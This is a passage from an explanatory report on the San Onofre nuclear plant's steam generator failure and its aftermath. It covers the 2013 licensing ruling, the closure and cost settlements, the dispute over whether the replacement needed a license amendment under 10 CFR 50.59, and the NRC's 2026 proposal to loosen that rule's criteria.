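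Edison's pending amendment addressed only the first reason. In discussing that reason, the board did not consider whether the tubes' predicted 11 months at full power met the specification for a five-month run. It cited the 11-month figure elsewhere as a sign of how badly the generators had performed, since the original ones had lasted about 28 years.

The physical evidence best supported the second reason, because the safety analysis report contained no analysis of in-plane instability. The board also noted that calculations had predicted in-plane instability in some generators where it never occurred, and that laboratory tests had failed to produce it even in tubes without supports.

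The third reason fits the rule less well. An activity that does not fit the safety analysis report counts as a test or experiment, but it needs an amendment only if it also meets one of the eight criteria. The board chose criterion 8, on methods of evaluation. Edison objected that this criterion applies only to methods described in the report and not to new inputs. The board replied that the report's analysis of thinned tubes had failed to protect Unit 3 and had to change. This was a good reason to add a vibration analysis, but it did not show that Edison proposed to depart from an existing method.

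The board said the staff was responsible for judging the plan's safety, and did not itself find the restart unsafe. It ended the case because Friends of the Earth had won the ruling it wanted. Any restart under the plan would now require a license amendment, with an opportunity for a public hearing.

### The closure and the fate of the ruling

Edison and the NRC staff had until June 7 to appeal (Macfarlane, 2013, *Statement of NRC Chairman Allison M. Macfarlane*). On that day, Edison announced that it would close both units permanently.

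In Southern California Edison's press release (2013), Ted Craver, the chief executive of its parent company, attributed the decision to "continuing uncertainty" about when or whether the plant could return to service. Davis (2013) reported in *SONGS to retire, decommission* that Craver, in a conference call for the media, called the board's ruling the "definitive" event because it showed the owners that a restart would take a long time.

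A week later the NRC staff asked the commissioners to vacate the ruling, which would cancel its legal effect. The commissioners did so on December 5, 2013. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) explained that the closure had left nothing to decide and that the agency normally vacates a ruling when events cut off an appeal. The commissioners took no position on whether the board had been right. The ruling had never been binding on other boards, and people in later cases may still cite its arguments.

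New York and Vermont had opposed the staff's request. Allison Macfarlane, the NRC's chairman, agreed that past practice supported vacating the ruling but questioned the practice. She worried that the agency would appear to reject the board's reasoning without having examined it.

### Wear, delay and the decision to close

The tube wear caused the shutdown and ruled out a quick return to normal operation. Even if the NRC had approved the restart plan in full, Edison would have run one reactor at 70 percent power for five months, then shut it down again for inspection. During those months, the plant would have produced about 35 percent of its usual output. Edison had no approved repair for either unit, and with both licenses due to expire in 2022, it had less than a decade to earn back the cost of a repair.

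The continuing delay was expensive. By the time of the closure, Edison had spent more than $500 million on repairs and replacement power, according to a Sacramento Bee story carried in the Geothermal Resources Council's *California Utility Will Close Troubled Nuclear Plant* (2013). In February 2013 the NRC had tentatively scheduled a decision on Unit 2 for late April or May. That date had passed, and the ruling could now lead to a contested hearing of unknown length.

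Some supporters of nuclear power blame the hearing process for the closure. *FOE's manipulative legal strategy for closing nuclear reactors*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argues that Friends of the Earth used the process to make waiting too costly. The post correctly notes that no NRC body had found the restart unsafe, but the NRC staff had not found it safe either, because it never finished its review. Edison had also applied for an amendment five weeks before the ruling, so it already faced a possible dispute over a hearing.

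The ruling probably brought the closure forward, and without it Edison might have had a chance to run Unit 2 for a few months. The ruling mattered so much because the wear had left Edison little to gain from a long wait. Keeping the original steam generators would not have kept the plant open for long. Craver said on the closure call that without replacements one unit would have had to shut down in 2012 and the other in 2015.

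### Who paid

California regulators approved $680 million for the replacement project and later reduced the amount to $671 million. Edison owned 78 percent of the plant, San Diego Gas & Electric 20 percent and the city of Riverside 2 percent. The two companies recovered their costs from customers through electricity rates.

State law allows the California Public Utilities Commission to cut a utility's rates when a major power plant has been out of service for nine months. The commission opened an investigation in November 2012. Its draft *Order Instituting Investigation Regarding San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* made all San Onofre costs collected since January 1, 2012, subject to refund. Customers were then paying more than $300 million a year to operate and maintain the plant, as well as a return on more than $800 million of investment. While the plant stood idle, the companies risked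 having to return much of this money.

Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric reached a settlement with consumer advocates and filed it on April 3, 2014. The commission approved it that November. Customers were to pay about $3.3 billion of roughly $4.7 billion in costs, while the companies gave up what remained of their investment in the new steam generators.

The settlement drew criticism after Edison disclosed in 2015 that one of its executives had privately discussed possible terms with the commission's president, Michael Peevey, at a hotel in Warsaw in March 2013. The commission reopened the case in 2016 and in July 2018 approved a revised settlement that spared customers about $775 million in further payments.

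The plant's owners also claimed about $7.6 billion from Mitsubishi in arbitration to recover their losses. In March 2017 the tribunal found that Mitsubishi had breached its contract, but it upheld a clause that capped the company's liability at about $137 million. It awarded the owners about $125 million, less than 2 percent of their claim. The owners also had to pay most of Mitsubishi's legal costs, which roughly halved the net amount.

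## Did the replacement need a license amendment? The dispute of 2012 to 2015

The licensing board's ruling of May 2013 concerned the restart of Unit 2. It did not settle whether Edison had violated 10 CFR 50.59 by installing the new steam generators in 2010 and 2011 without a license amendment. The NRC's final conclusion, in October 2015, was that Edison had not needed an amendment. A year earlier, the agency's inspector general had found too many gaps in the record to be sure whether one was needed.

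The dispute mixed three separate questions: whether Edison followed the rule, whether the rule was well designed, and whether a license review would have caught the fault in the generators. Edison could have broken the rule in a way that didn't affect the tubes, or followed it exactly and still installed a bad design.

### The case for an amendment

Friends of the Earth's *Petition to Intervene and Request for Hearing* (2012), filed on June 18, lists major changes that Edison had made without a license amendment, such as removing the stay cylinder and replacing the tube supports. The group argued that these changes created risks that the safety analysis report did not consider, and cited the worn tubes as proof. The NRC had approved two related sets of license changes in June 2009, but Friends of the Earth called them incomplete.

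The group also argued that Edison had set out to avoid a review. Edison had asked bidders to "guarantee in writing" that their design was licensable, and its specification called for an engineering evaluation to justify replacing the generators without prior NRC approval. In a trade magazine in January 2012, two of the engineers, Boguslaw Olek and Tomoyuki Inoue, described doing the work under 10 CFR 50.59 as the project's "major premise".

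Fairewinds Associates' *San Onofre Units 2 and 3 Replacement Steam Generators* (2013), a presentation to the NRC by the group's engineering consultants, has a section on the "magnitude" of the design changes. A stronger argument for requiring an amendment is that the changes affected one another, in a generator larger than any Mitsubishi had built with this arrangement of tubes. Magnitude is a weaker argument because an owner can change many things at once without raising any risk. Edison's own vice president had warned in 2004 that design flaws could wear out the tubes. Without experience of a similar generator, Edison arguably had no basis for saying that a tube failure was no more likely than before.

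This argument would have been powerful under the 1968 version of the rule, which covered any change that might make a malfunction more likely. But Edison acted under the 1999 version. Under the industry's guide to that version, an increase in likelihood counts only if engineers can discern it, so uncertainty about a new design favors the owner.

### The case against

Edison and the NRC staff answered that the eight criteria concern a change's effects. In their review for the NRC, Dapas and colleagues wrote that the need for approval "does not depend on the size or complexity" of a modification. Edison expected the new generators to do the same job as the old ones, with less corrosion and wear.

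The safety analysis report also contained few details that the new design could contradict. The NRC team that inspected San Onofre after the leak noted that the report did not explain how the original generators relied on the stay cylinder, the tubesheet, the support plates or the shape of the tubes to perform their safety functions. The report also did not describe how engineers had calculated the flow around the original tubes. Criterion 8 covers only methods described in the report, so it did not cover FIT-III, the program that miscalculated the flow. "If the methodology is not in the FSAR, they didn't depart from it," a senior inspector told the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

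That reading fits the text of the rule, but it means that the less an owner's safety analysis report contains about a piece of equipment, the fewer changes to it the owner has to evaluate.

The staff concluded that the real fault was in design control. Edison should have found the flow error while checking Mitsubishi's design, before it began its 50.59 review. Edison missed the error then, so it could not account for it in the evaluation.

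The staff saw nothing wrong with designing the generators to avoid an amendment. The industry guide lets an owner redesign a change so that it can go ahead without approval. Dapas and colleagues reasoned that a change that meets the criteria keeps the public adequately protected. This is hard to reconcile with their own point that 10 CFR 50.59 is not a final determination of safety. Edison had concluded that its generators met the criteria, yet some of their tubes might not have survived a broken steam line.

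The two sides disagreed most about whether the criteria refer to the effects an owner's engineers expect from a change or to its actual effects. If expected effects count, Edison could reasonably conclude that the tubes were no more likely to fail. If actual effects count, the new generators plainly exceeded the criteria. Friends of the Earth's *Smoke and Mirrors* (2012) quotes an NRC risk analyst who assumed that year that the damage had at least doubled the frequency of a tube rupture, far more than the 10 percent increase the guide allows.

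### The inspections of 2012

In its report of July 18, 2012, the NRC's inspection team concluded that Edison had reviewed the major design changes in accordance with 10 CFR 50.59. It left ten matters unresolved, including whether Edison had properly justified two changes of method.

Friends of the Earth published its rebuttal six days later. It accused the NRC of presenting the findings as an exoneration and quoted the cover letter, in which the head of the agency's Texas office wrote that such a team is not responsible for determining compliance. NRC procedures contained the same limit. But the team also had instructions to make sure that Edison had properly reviewed all design changes, and its leader later said this was meant to include the 50.59 review.

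A project manager at NRC headquarters, who was not a member of the team and did not work at the plant, did most of that review. He read Edison's entire screening and evaluation and a sample of the supporting documents. He also checked that the changes Edison had evaluated appeared in the updated safety analysis report, but he did not check whether the report contained changes that Edison had left out of its screening.

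A smaller team returned to the unresolved items in August and September. The NRC published its findings on November 9, 2012, and closed eight of the ten items. The inspectors treated ABAQUS as a new method for calculating stresses and found that Edison should have shown that the NRC had approved it for that use. They recorded only a minor violation of the rule's record-keeping requirement, because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch from ANSYS would have needed approval.

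The inspectors found no violation in Edison's decision to drop another program, STRUDL, from its analysis of the tubes. STRUDL had given the old analysis extra margin, and the inspectors accepted that the new analysis had enough margin without it.

The day before the NRC published these findings, its commissioners sent the petition's complaint about the replacement to the agency's staff, as Friends of the Earth's *Feds launch two new proceedings to address safety concerns raised by petition* (2012) reports. The staff handled it under 10 CFR 2.206, which allows anyone to ask the NRC for enforcement action. Friends of the Earth urged the agency to exclude employees who had failed to oversee the installation properly. It wanted the NRC to order Edison to apply for a license amendment, and in January 2013 it also asked the agency to suspend both licenses until Edison had the amendment.

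### The White finding

The most serious violation that the NRC found at San Onofre was of the requirement for design control, not of 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC (2013) announced Edison's violation on September 23, 2013. The agency grades violations by color, from green (least serious) through white and yellow to red. It proposed a white finding for Unit 3, meaning low to moderate safety significance, and a green one for Unit 2, whose tubes had kept their strength. It also sent Mitsubishi a notice that its design work had not met requirements.

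The NRC confirmed the white finding on December 23. Edison had failed to verify two aspects of the design: the flow of steam and water through the generators and the vibration this flow could cause. The agency dated these failures to January and April 2008 and concluded that they led to the leak. Edison had also violated the technical specification on steam generator tubes, because tubes in Unit 3 had lost their required strength.

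The finding supports the staff's view that the main failure came before the 50.59 review, but it does not show that the review was sound. The NRC held Edison responsible under design control for an error it should have found, yet the staff accepted the same error as a reason for Edison's mistaken answer under 10 CFR 50.59. An owner's failure to check a design properly can therefore be the reason it complies with 10 CFR 50.59.

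A separate NRC office investigated whether an Edison employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete or inaccurate information about the replacement. It closed the case in May 2014 without substantiating the allegation. A technical review of Edison's screenings and evaluations, done at the office's request, also found no specific signs of wrongdoing.

### The inspector general's evidence

Staff of the NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 30 NRC employees and four current or former Edison employees. They also compared Edison's screening line by line with the mechanical systems section of the safety analysis report, which the headquarters project manager had not done. The office reported on October 2, 2014, that at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation appeared in that section but not in the screening. An experienced NRC inspector who reviewed the section thought that Edison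 should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of the 41 computer codes listed there.

NRC managers replied that they lacked the information to say whether Edison should have listed the 14 changes. They could not tell whether Edison had replaced some of the old programs, or whether anyone had tested the new ones for this use. Some of the changes might have properly screened out, and the rule did not require Edison to keep a record of those. The project manager thought Edison should have listed the 14 changes, but pointed out that leaving a change out of the paperwork did not mean it needed approval.

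Two NRC branch chiefs reviewed the whole package at the inspector general's request. They objected to unsupported general claims, including the "vast improvement" in materials. One called the package a large screening document that "lacks substance" on close reading. They also found a more basic mistake, which was that Edison had left out some required evaluations. In several places, engineers had redone an analysis to show that the new generators still met requirements, and the industry guide requires an evaluation for such changes.

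One of the branch chiefs said that if he had seen the package in 2009, he would have told Edison its documentation was inadequate. He could not tell from it whether Edison needed an amendment. The other noted that errors in the 50.59 process do not by themselves show that a design is unacceptable.

### "Similar" and "intended" uses

The inspector general also challenged how the NRC had resolved the issue of the switch to ABAQUS. The rule calls for NRC approval "for the intended application", but the follow-up inspectors had relied on the program's use at other plants "in similar applications".

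The inspector responsible said nobody had done exactly the same tube calculations before, so he looked for comparable ones. "Tubes are tubes and metal is metal," he told the inspector general's staff. He had not looked for explicit NRC approval, and after the staff showed him the wording of the rule, he said his inspection plan was "probably flawed".

Several of the examples he had used were research reports prepared for the NRC, on subjects such as a reactor vessel head and welds between different metals. The acting director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, the NRC's licensing office, said research reports do not amount to approval. The best example was Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas. When the NRC licensed it, the agency accepted the use of ABAQUS to calculate how pipes would respond if one broke. The Texas office argued in August 2014 that this met the requirement, but the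 acting director called that debatable.

He also doubted that ABAQUS was a new method. He thought Edison had changed one element of an existing method, as the company had said from the start. The head of the NRC's licensing office was thus not sure he agreed with the agency's finding against Edison, and the responsible inspector no longer fully defended the justification for treating the violation as minor. Dapas and colleagues later reported that the agency's experts on the rule agreed there had been a violation.

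Even if Edison had needed a license amendment to use ABAQUS, a review of that program alone would not have covered the flow of steam and water, so it would not have prevented the damage to the tubes.

### Disagreement among NRC officials

Senior officials gave the inspector general widely differing answers when asked whether Edison had needed an amendment and whether a license review could have found the fault.

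| Official | Did Edison need an amendment? | Would a license review have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the Texas office until March 2013 | Thought the 2012 team had reached defensible conclusions, but favored requiring amendments for major parts like these | Reviewers would have asked good questions; knowing what it knows now, the NRC would not approve the design |
| His deputy, who succeeded him | Yes, in hindsight | The NRC would not have approved the design |
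| Deputy head of the Texas office in 2014 | No, judging by what inspectors had examined, but a definite answer would need more inspection | Doubtful |
| Acting director of reactor regulation in 2014 | Could not say either way | No |
| Deputy executive director | Gave no direct answer | Possibly |

The former deputy thought the change had met criterion 2 because the severe flow conditions and weak support at the tube bends had made a malfunction more than minimally more likely. He said that some of his colleagues agreed, while others thought that the change had met the criterion but that the NRC should not penalize Edison for something the company did not know. A branch chief who had overseen San Onofre similarly said that some answers in Edison's screening would have to be "yes" today, but that the company could not have predicted the error in the flow program.

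The Texas office never ruled on the matter. He said it held back because of the separate investigation and because the board reviewing the petition from Friends of the Earth was responsible for answering the same question. The board answered it in 2015, relying heavily on the Texas office's inspections.

### The decision of 2015

Dapas, Dean and Tracy sent their lessons-learned report to the NRC's executive director on March 6, 2015. They concluded that 10 CFR 50.59 remained adequate, even for large and complex replacements, and that Edison's evaluation was unrelated to the design error that caused the leak. They promised more training for inspectors and clearer advice for owners. They also wrote that the 2012 inspectors had found Edison's conclusion consistent with the rule, but the inspector general had found that those inspectors never recorded an answer to the overall question.

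Dapas ran the Texas office and Dean directed the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, so both were reviewing work by their own organizations. Dean also signed the decision on the petition.

The agency had sent Friends of the Earth a proposed decision in February 2015. The group complained that the agency had ignored the inspector general's findings and avoided the question of whether Edison had needed an amendment. Dean issued a decision in July, then replaced it on October 2 with the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (DD-15-07) to state the answer more clearly.

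Dean rejected the request for an order because an order would no longer serve a purpose. Edison had removed the fuel from both reactors and could not legally run them again, so an amendment would have had no effect on safety. He also ruled that Edison's conclusion that it needed no amendment was "consistent with the requirements of 10 CFR 50.59".

Dean's reasons do not fully support that ruling. He wrote that Edison had shown ABAQUS to be approved for the intended application, but did not address the inspector's admission that he had looked only for similar uses. The petition board had concluded that further work was not warranted to "conclusively determine" whether the inspector general's other findings involved more violations or changes that needed an amendment. The NRC thus ruled that the replacement as a whole had not needed approval, but declined to find out whether the missing changes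 had.

The agency's decision to stop there is understandable, because the plant was closed and inspectors would have had to reconstruct engineering decisions from as much as ten years earlier. But the evidence supports only a more limited conclusion than Dean's. Edison did not follow the process properly, because it left out changes it should have listed and gave poor reasons for others. Nobody established whether any of those changes required an amendment, so the acting director's answer in 2014, that he could not say either way, fits the record better than the final ruling.

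For the redesign itself, the harder question is what Edison should have known. Its staff had repeatedly questioned FIT-III, and the leader of the 2012 inspection said his team thought Edison might have found the problem if it had pursued those doubts. An owner that suspects its calculations are wrong is less justified in relying on them to conclude that a risk has not increased. The NRC treated this as a design control issue and never ruled on whether it also affected Edison's answers under 10 CFR 50.59.

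### Was the rule well designed?

The former director of reactor regulation, who held the post from 2009 to 2014, told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the rule had worked well. Over 12 years, inspectors had made 138 findings about its use, none of them particularly significant for safety. Dozens of plants had replaced their steam generators under it without trouble. He said the rule was never meant to stop an owner from buying bad equipment. The acting director said that the leak had been well within what the plant's accident analysis covered, and that the NRC reviews changes to protect the public, not the owner's investment.

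This record is evidence that most replacements did not need prior review, but it is weaker evidence that the rule identifies the ones that do. Inspectors look at a small share of changes, and in 2009 they passed the San Onofre package without a finding. The release of radiation was also small partly by luck, since the damaged tubes could have ruptured before they leaked.

The official who had run the Texas office until 2013 thought the NRC should take some changes out of the process altogether. He said it was worth the agency's time to review any major component of the reactor's cooling system through a license amendment. Leaving something as complicated as a steam generator to the inspection program "may be risky", he said, because inspectors do not work at the same level of detail as license reviewers.

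His proposal would remove the owner's discretion where a mistake could have the most serious consequences, but it would also require many reviews of ordinary designs. Dapas and colleagues compared San Onofre's generators with those at other plants and found that, on the limited evidence available, the conditions around its tubes went beyond the industry's successful experience. A narrower requirement to review designs outside proven experience would have covered San Onofre but not most other replacements. None of the eight criteria includes such a test.

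The rule also depends on the quality of the safety analysis report. San Onofre's contained little about the design of its steam generators, partly because manufacturers treat such details as trade secrets. During the 2012 inspection, regional staff noticed that Edison had made many changes to the generators over 25 years without recording them in the report. NRC project managers were supposed to review each update to a plant's report within 90 days, but the inspector general found that they had met this deadline for only five of 21 recent updates from various plants. Edison had submitted six updates for San Onofre over ten years, and the NRC had documented reviews of two.

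These weaknesses affect every step of the process. If the safety analysis report omits what a part does, an owner can honestly conclude that a new part changes nothing the report describes, and an inspector using the same report to check the owner's work will probably agree.

### Would a license review have caught the fault?

The best argument that it would have comes from the former head of the Texas office. He said that reviewers would certainly have questioned the 95 percent void fraction, because "no other plant in the industry is over 90 percent", and would have wanted to understand why San Onofre was so unusual.

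Much of the other criticism of the design depends on facts that emerged after the leak. The former deputy, for example, said that the NRC would never have approved the generators, but that he could not speak to what was known in 2009 or 2010. But FIT-III had predicted a void fraction of 95 percent during the design, and Edison and Mitsubishi had spent months trying to lower it. An NRC reviewer could have seen the figure, asked about it and learned of the changes the companies had rejected.

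Even if NRC reviewers had asked about the void fraction, they might not have discovered the danger. The NRC had no limit for it, and Edison could have answered with the joint design team's favorable comparison with another plant and its low calculated stability ratios. Those ratios depended on the faulty flow figures from FIT-III, and reviewers would have received the same figures.

The claim that San Onofre was unique may also be wrong. Calculations for Edison's restart plan put the peak void fraction at Plant A, whose tubes had not collided, within one percentage point of San Onofre's. These calculations used a different method from the one that gave 95 percent in the design, so the results cannot be compared directly with that figure. But they suggest that a reviewer who looked hard for similar plants might have found one that seemed reassuring.

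The deputy head of the Texas office in 2014 was skeptical for this reason. He said that if an owner explains its model and reports the result, the NRC may accept it, but reviewers would not find an error in the model or its inputs.

They could have found it by making their own calculation. An NRC research engineer made one during the 2012 inspection, and the agency found that some tubes failed one of Mitsubishi's design tests. The same calculation in 2006 could have given the NRC a reason to reject the design, even though nobody was then looking for vibration within the plane of the tube bends.

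Reviewers probably would not have gone that far. Dapas and colleagues acknowledged that the NRC's review guidance was vague about vibration in steam generator tubes. A 2007 revision had made clear that reviewers should consider it but did not specify how closely. In 2015 the staff was still planning guidance to help reviewers recognize designs outside proven experience and examine the computer methods behind them.

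To influence the design at reasonable cost, a review would also have had to begin around 2005, when the companies were still choosing among ways to reduce the void fraction. Mitsubishi finished the Unit 2 generators in April 2008. Edison applied for the two related sets of license changes that June, and the NRC took almost a year to approve them. If Edison had included the whole design in the same application, reviewers would have been judging finished equipment, and any serious objection would have meant rebuilding or scrapping it.

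On balance, a license review would have improved the chances of finding the fault, but the NRC would probably still have approved the generators. To find the fault, reviewers would have had to notice the void fraction, reject a plausible explanation for it and then repeat the flow calculation with another program. They could have done all of this, but neither their guidance nor the industry's experience suggested repeating the calculation.

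It might also have helped if Edison had planned from the start to apply for an amendment. Difficulty under 10 CFR 50.59 would then not have counted against the changes that Mitsubishi studied for lowering the void fraction. The companies could have weighed those changes on engineering merits and cost, though they might still have rejected them.

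## How the rule has changed since San Onofre, 2015 to 2026

Between 2015 and mid-2026, the NRC changed its inspections and guidance but left the eight criteria of 10 CFR 50.59 as they had stood since 1999. In July 2026 it proposed to loosen three of them. The proposal would let owners use risk calculations to show that an accident or malfunction had become only minimally more likely. It would also let them change some methods of evaluation without NRC review, if the agency had approved their program for checking computer models. The proposal was not yet final in early December 2026.

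### Inspections after San Onofre

The review by Dapas and colleagues led to 17 actions on eight topics, only one of which was 10 CFR 50.59. The most substantial actions concerned the physical cause of the tube wear and the NRC's communication with the public. For 10 CFR 50.59, the officials chose more training and better internal procedures over a new rule, because they considered the errors in Edison's review tangential to the cause of the wear.

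The staff also planned to revise its inspection procedures to flag major modifications that technical experts might need to examine before the equipment began operating. This addressed a weakness of the 2009 inspection, in which a fairly new inspector spent two to three days on the steam generator package. A specialist might have asked about the void fraction. But an inspection before startup, like the one in 2009, can come too late to change a design at reasonable cost.

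Other actions called for work with industry and professional organizations to update standards and guidelines. If designers now check for vibration within the plane of the tube bends, they should avoid the same failure at another plant, whether or not the NRC reviews the design. New standards would help less against a type of failure nobody has seen yet.

The former head of the NRC's Texas office favored requiring a license amendment for every major component of the reactor's cooling system, but the NRC did not adopt the idea. An owner replacing steam generators in 2026 still applied the criteria Edison had used.

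### Digital controls

Much of the later work on 10 CFR 50.59 concerned digital controls, which owners were installing to replace older analog equipment. Plants have duplicate safety systems so that one can fail without disabling the others. If the duplicates all run the same software, a single fault could disable them together, which engineers call a common cause failure.

Such a failure could cause a malfunction with a different result from any in the safety analysis report. That would meet criterion 6, and the owner would need a license amendment for the upgrade. But since 1993 the NRC has classed these failures as less likely than the events a plant's design must handle. Owners and the NRC therefore had to decide how much weight to give such an unlikely failure.

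The Nuclear Energy Institute drafted a supplement on digital equipment for its guide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted a first revision of its own guide, which dated from November 2000, and by July 2026 was working on the fourth revision. That month it was still asking the public whether its latest proposal dealt adequately with digital controls.

Engineers knew about common cause failures and could debate how likely they were, but at San Onofre nobody had considered the type of vibration that damaged the tubes. Guidance on judging known failures would therefore not have helped there.

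### The proposal under Executive Order 14300

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. One result was *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that the NRC published on July 16, 2026. The 553-page proposal (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) covers subjects from reactor siting to license renewal, and the NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

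The agency is amending 10 CFR 50.59 mainly to stop spending effort on changes that matter little to safety. It does not mention San Onofre in its explanation of the amendments.

Another part of the package concerns quality assurance, which includes design control, the requirement that Edison violated. Only new plants that copy a design already built and operated could follow a simpler set of requirements, and the NRC might no longer need to oversee their suppliers. The option would therefore not cover replacement parts at an existing plant like San Onofre. An NRC official said in July that the agency could still inspect a supplier after a defect or an allegation, according to the transcript of the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026).

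The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is an independent group of experts that advises the NRC's commissioners. In its letter of July 24, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee supported the package "at a high level" but warned that the NRC had written so many changes so quickly that some might contradict each other, and that removing detailed requirements could create new safety weaknesses. In November the NRC announced a rule to focus the committee's work on safety-significant issues, including novel reactor technologies, as reported in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

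The public had 45 days to comment on the July proposal. The Union of Concerned Scientists had already objected to a different part of the package, which allows for fuel fragments escaping from their metal cladding in an accident.

At the committee's July meeting, an NRC executive said the agency hoped to finalize the rule later that year. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order, so the July proposal was still pending. No final version had appeared by early December. The existing criteria apply until one takes effect, and the final text may differ from the proposal. The NRC proposed a second overhaul of its reactor rules in September, but the main changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) do not include 10 CFR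 50.59.

### Using risk calculations to show that an increase is minimal

A probabilistic risk assessment is a model of the ways a plant could have a serious accident. Engineers list the events that could start one and estimate how often each would happen. They then estimate how likely the safety equipment and operators are to fail to stop it, and add up the results. The two main results are:

- **Core damage frequency:** how often, per year of running one reactor, the fuel would overheat and suffer serious damage.
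- **Large early release frequency:** how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before emergency measures could protect people nearby.

In 1999 the commissioners did not let owners use these risk assessments under 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC now argues that the methods have matured, that it already relies on them for other decisions, and that they can reveal risks a traditional safety analysis misses. Risk assessment is already central to the license for some new plants. *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* describes separate guidance for these plants, to which the eight criteria "may not readily apply".

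The proposal would add 50.59(e), which would let an owner use results from its risk model to show that a change does not cause "more than a minimal increase" under criteria 1 and 2, which cover the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. The other six criteria would still apply. The NRC would need to have already accepted the model for another purpose, and the model would have to fully cover the change. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and "defense in depth", several layers of protection that do not all depend on each other.

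The proposed regulation contains no numerical limits. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives these:

| Measure, per reactor-year | Increase from one change | Total for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | Less than 5 in 10 million | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release frequency | Less than 5 in 100 million | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

The current 10 percent test compares an accident's new frequency with its old one, while the proposed test measures how much the change adds to the whole plant's risk.

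Suppose a change doubles the frequency of an accident from 3 to 6 per 1,000 reactor-years, and that 1 in 10,000 such accidents damages the core. The change adds 3 in 10 million to the core damage frequency. In this illustration, the result depends on whether the containment building would hold the radioactive material:

| | Accident inside containment | Steam generator tube rupture |
|---|---|---|
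| Added core damage frequency | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
| Share of core damage that leads to a large early release | 1 in 100 | All |
| Added large early release frequency | 3 in a billion | 3 in 10 million |
| Current 10 percent test | Fails | Fails |
| Proposed numerical test | Passes | Fails |

The tube rupture fails because a broken tube can let radioactive material bypass the containment building. The rupture exceeds the limit on large early releases by a factor of six. With these figures, an owner could increase the frequency of tube ruptures by only about 17 percent, which is not much looser than the current test. The proposal is much more permissive for accidents the building would contain.

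The limits on total risk would not restrict most individual changes. A plant with a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 could make about 160 changes, each adding almost the maximum allowed, before it reached the limit. Because owners could keep using engineering judgment and the existing tests, they would have little reason to calculate the risk of a change unless they expected the result to help them avoid an amendment.

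The committee accepted the use of risk results and thought that decades of outside review had improved the models. It was more concerned about the requirement to preserve safety margins and defense in depth. Under the draft guidance, owners would document and justify how they had met this requirement, but there were few criteria for deciding whether they had. NRC staff check such judgments when they review risk-based amendments. Under the proposal, owners would make these judgments alone, so the committee recommended that the staff audit early "self-approvals" and adjust the guidance if necessary.

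### Changing methods without NRC review

The proposal would also amend criterion 8, under which owners often need approval to change a method of evaluation. The NRC argues that this discourages them from adopting better tools. Many plants' methods date from when computers were far less powerful. A newer program may predict a lower pressure in an accident because it is more accurate, but the owner may still need an amendment to use it. The agency cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 2023 issued guidance on judging the credibility of models, and the aviation industry, which is developing a standard.

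Under a new regulation, 10 CFR 50.221, an owner could set up a program with three kinds of checks. Verification tests whether a computer code solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the code's predictions with experiments or experience to see whether the equations describe the real world well enough. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be.

Once the NRC had approved the program for a particular application, the owner could adopt a new method that passed the program's checks. The NRC would require a process tailored to each method of evaluation, because different calculations can go wrong in different ways.

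The rigor of the checks would depend on how likely a model is to mislead its users and how serious the consequences would be.

| Risk from the model | Who confirms that the checks are adequate |
|---|---|
| Low | The owner, through its own quality assurance procedures |
| Medium | Possibly an outside organization, independent of the people who built the model |
| High | The NRC, usually through a license amendment or its review of a technical report |

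The proposed text does not specify who assigns a model to a risk level. The owner would presumably do so under its approved program, so the assignments would depend heavily on how precisely that program defines the levels.

The change can also reduce safety margins, a drawback that the NRC's examples of better tools tend to obscure. Pessimistic assumptions in the old methods create margins that can cover errors engineers did not know about. In 1999 the commissioners wanted oversight of those margins because they formed part of the basis for each license. A more accurate method can remove them, leaving the plant less protected if the new method is wrong.

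The committee thought an approved program would compensate for the loss of detailed NRC review. But it doubted that the option would suit new types of reactor, even though the NRC had described them as particularly likely to benefit. Their owners have little operating experience to validate a model against. The committee expected the program to appeal more to established suppliers, which have long records and plenty of test data.

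### San Onofre and the proposed risk test

The risk test would not have applied to San Onofre's redesign as Edison handled it. An owner would use the test when evaluating a change against criteria 1 and 2, but Edison had already screened out the physical changes. The proposal does not change the screening process.

If Edison had evaluated the redesign, the redesign would almost certainly have passed the numerical test. A plant's risk model does not normally calculate the flow around steam generator tubes. Instead, engineers enter a frequency for tube ruptures, usually drawn from experience at many plants, and adjust it if needed. Edison's only flow figures came from FIT-III, which made the flow look safely below the speed at which the tubes would become unstable. Its engineers would have had no reason to raise the frequency, and might have lowered it because the new alloy resisted cracking.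 The calculated risk would have stayed the same or fallen.

The damage that followed suggests a very different figure for the added risk. The NRC grades violations by color, and each color corresponds to a range of added risk. It graded Edison's design control violation at Unit 3 White, which covers an added core damage frequency of 1 to 10 in a million per reactor-year, or an added large early release frequency a tenth as high. These ranges are two to 20 times the proposed limits for a single change.

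The comparison is only approximate, because the NRC grades a violation after the event, when it knows what went wrong, while an owner must predict the effect of a change. The NRC graded the Unit 2 violation green, which covers any added risk below the white range, so the added risk there could have been above or below the proposed limit.

The proposed limits seem strict enough, at least for Unit 3. If Edison had known how the unit's tubes would behave, it would have found that the redesign exceeded them. But the limits are of little use when an engineering error makes the risk look like zero.

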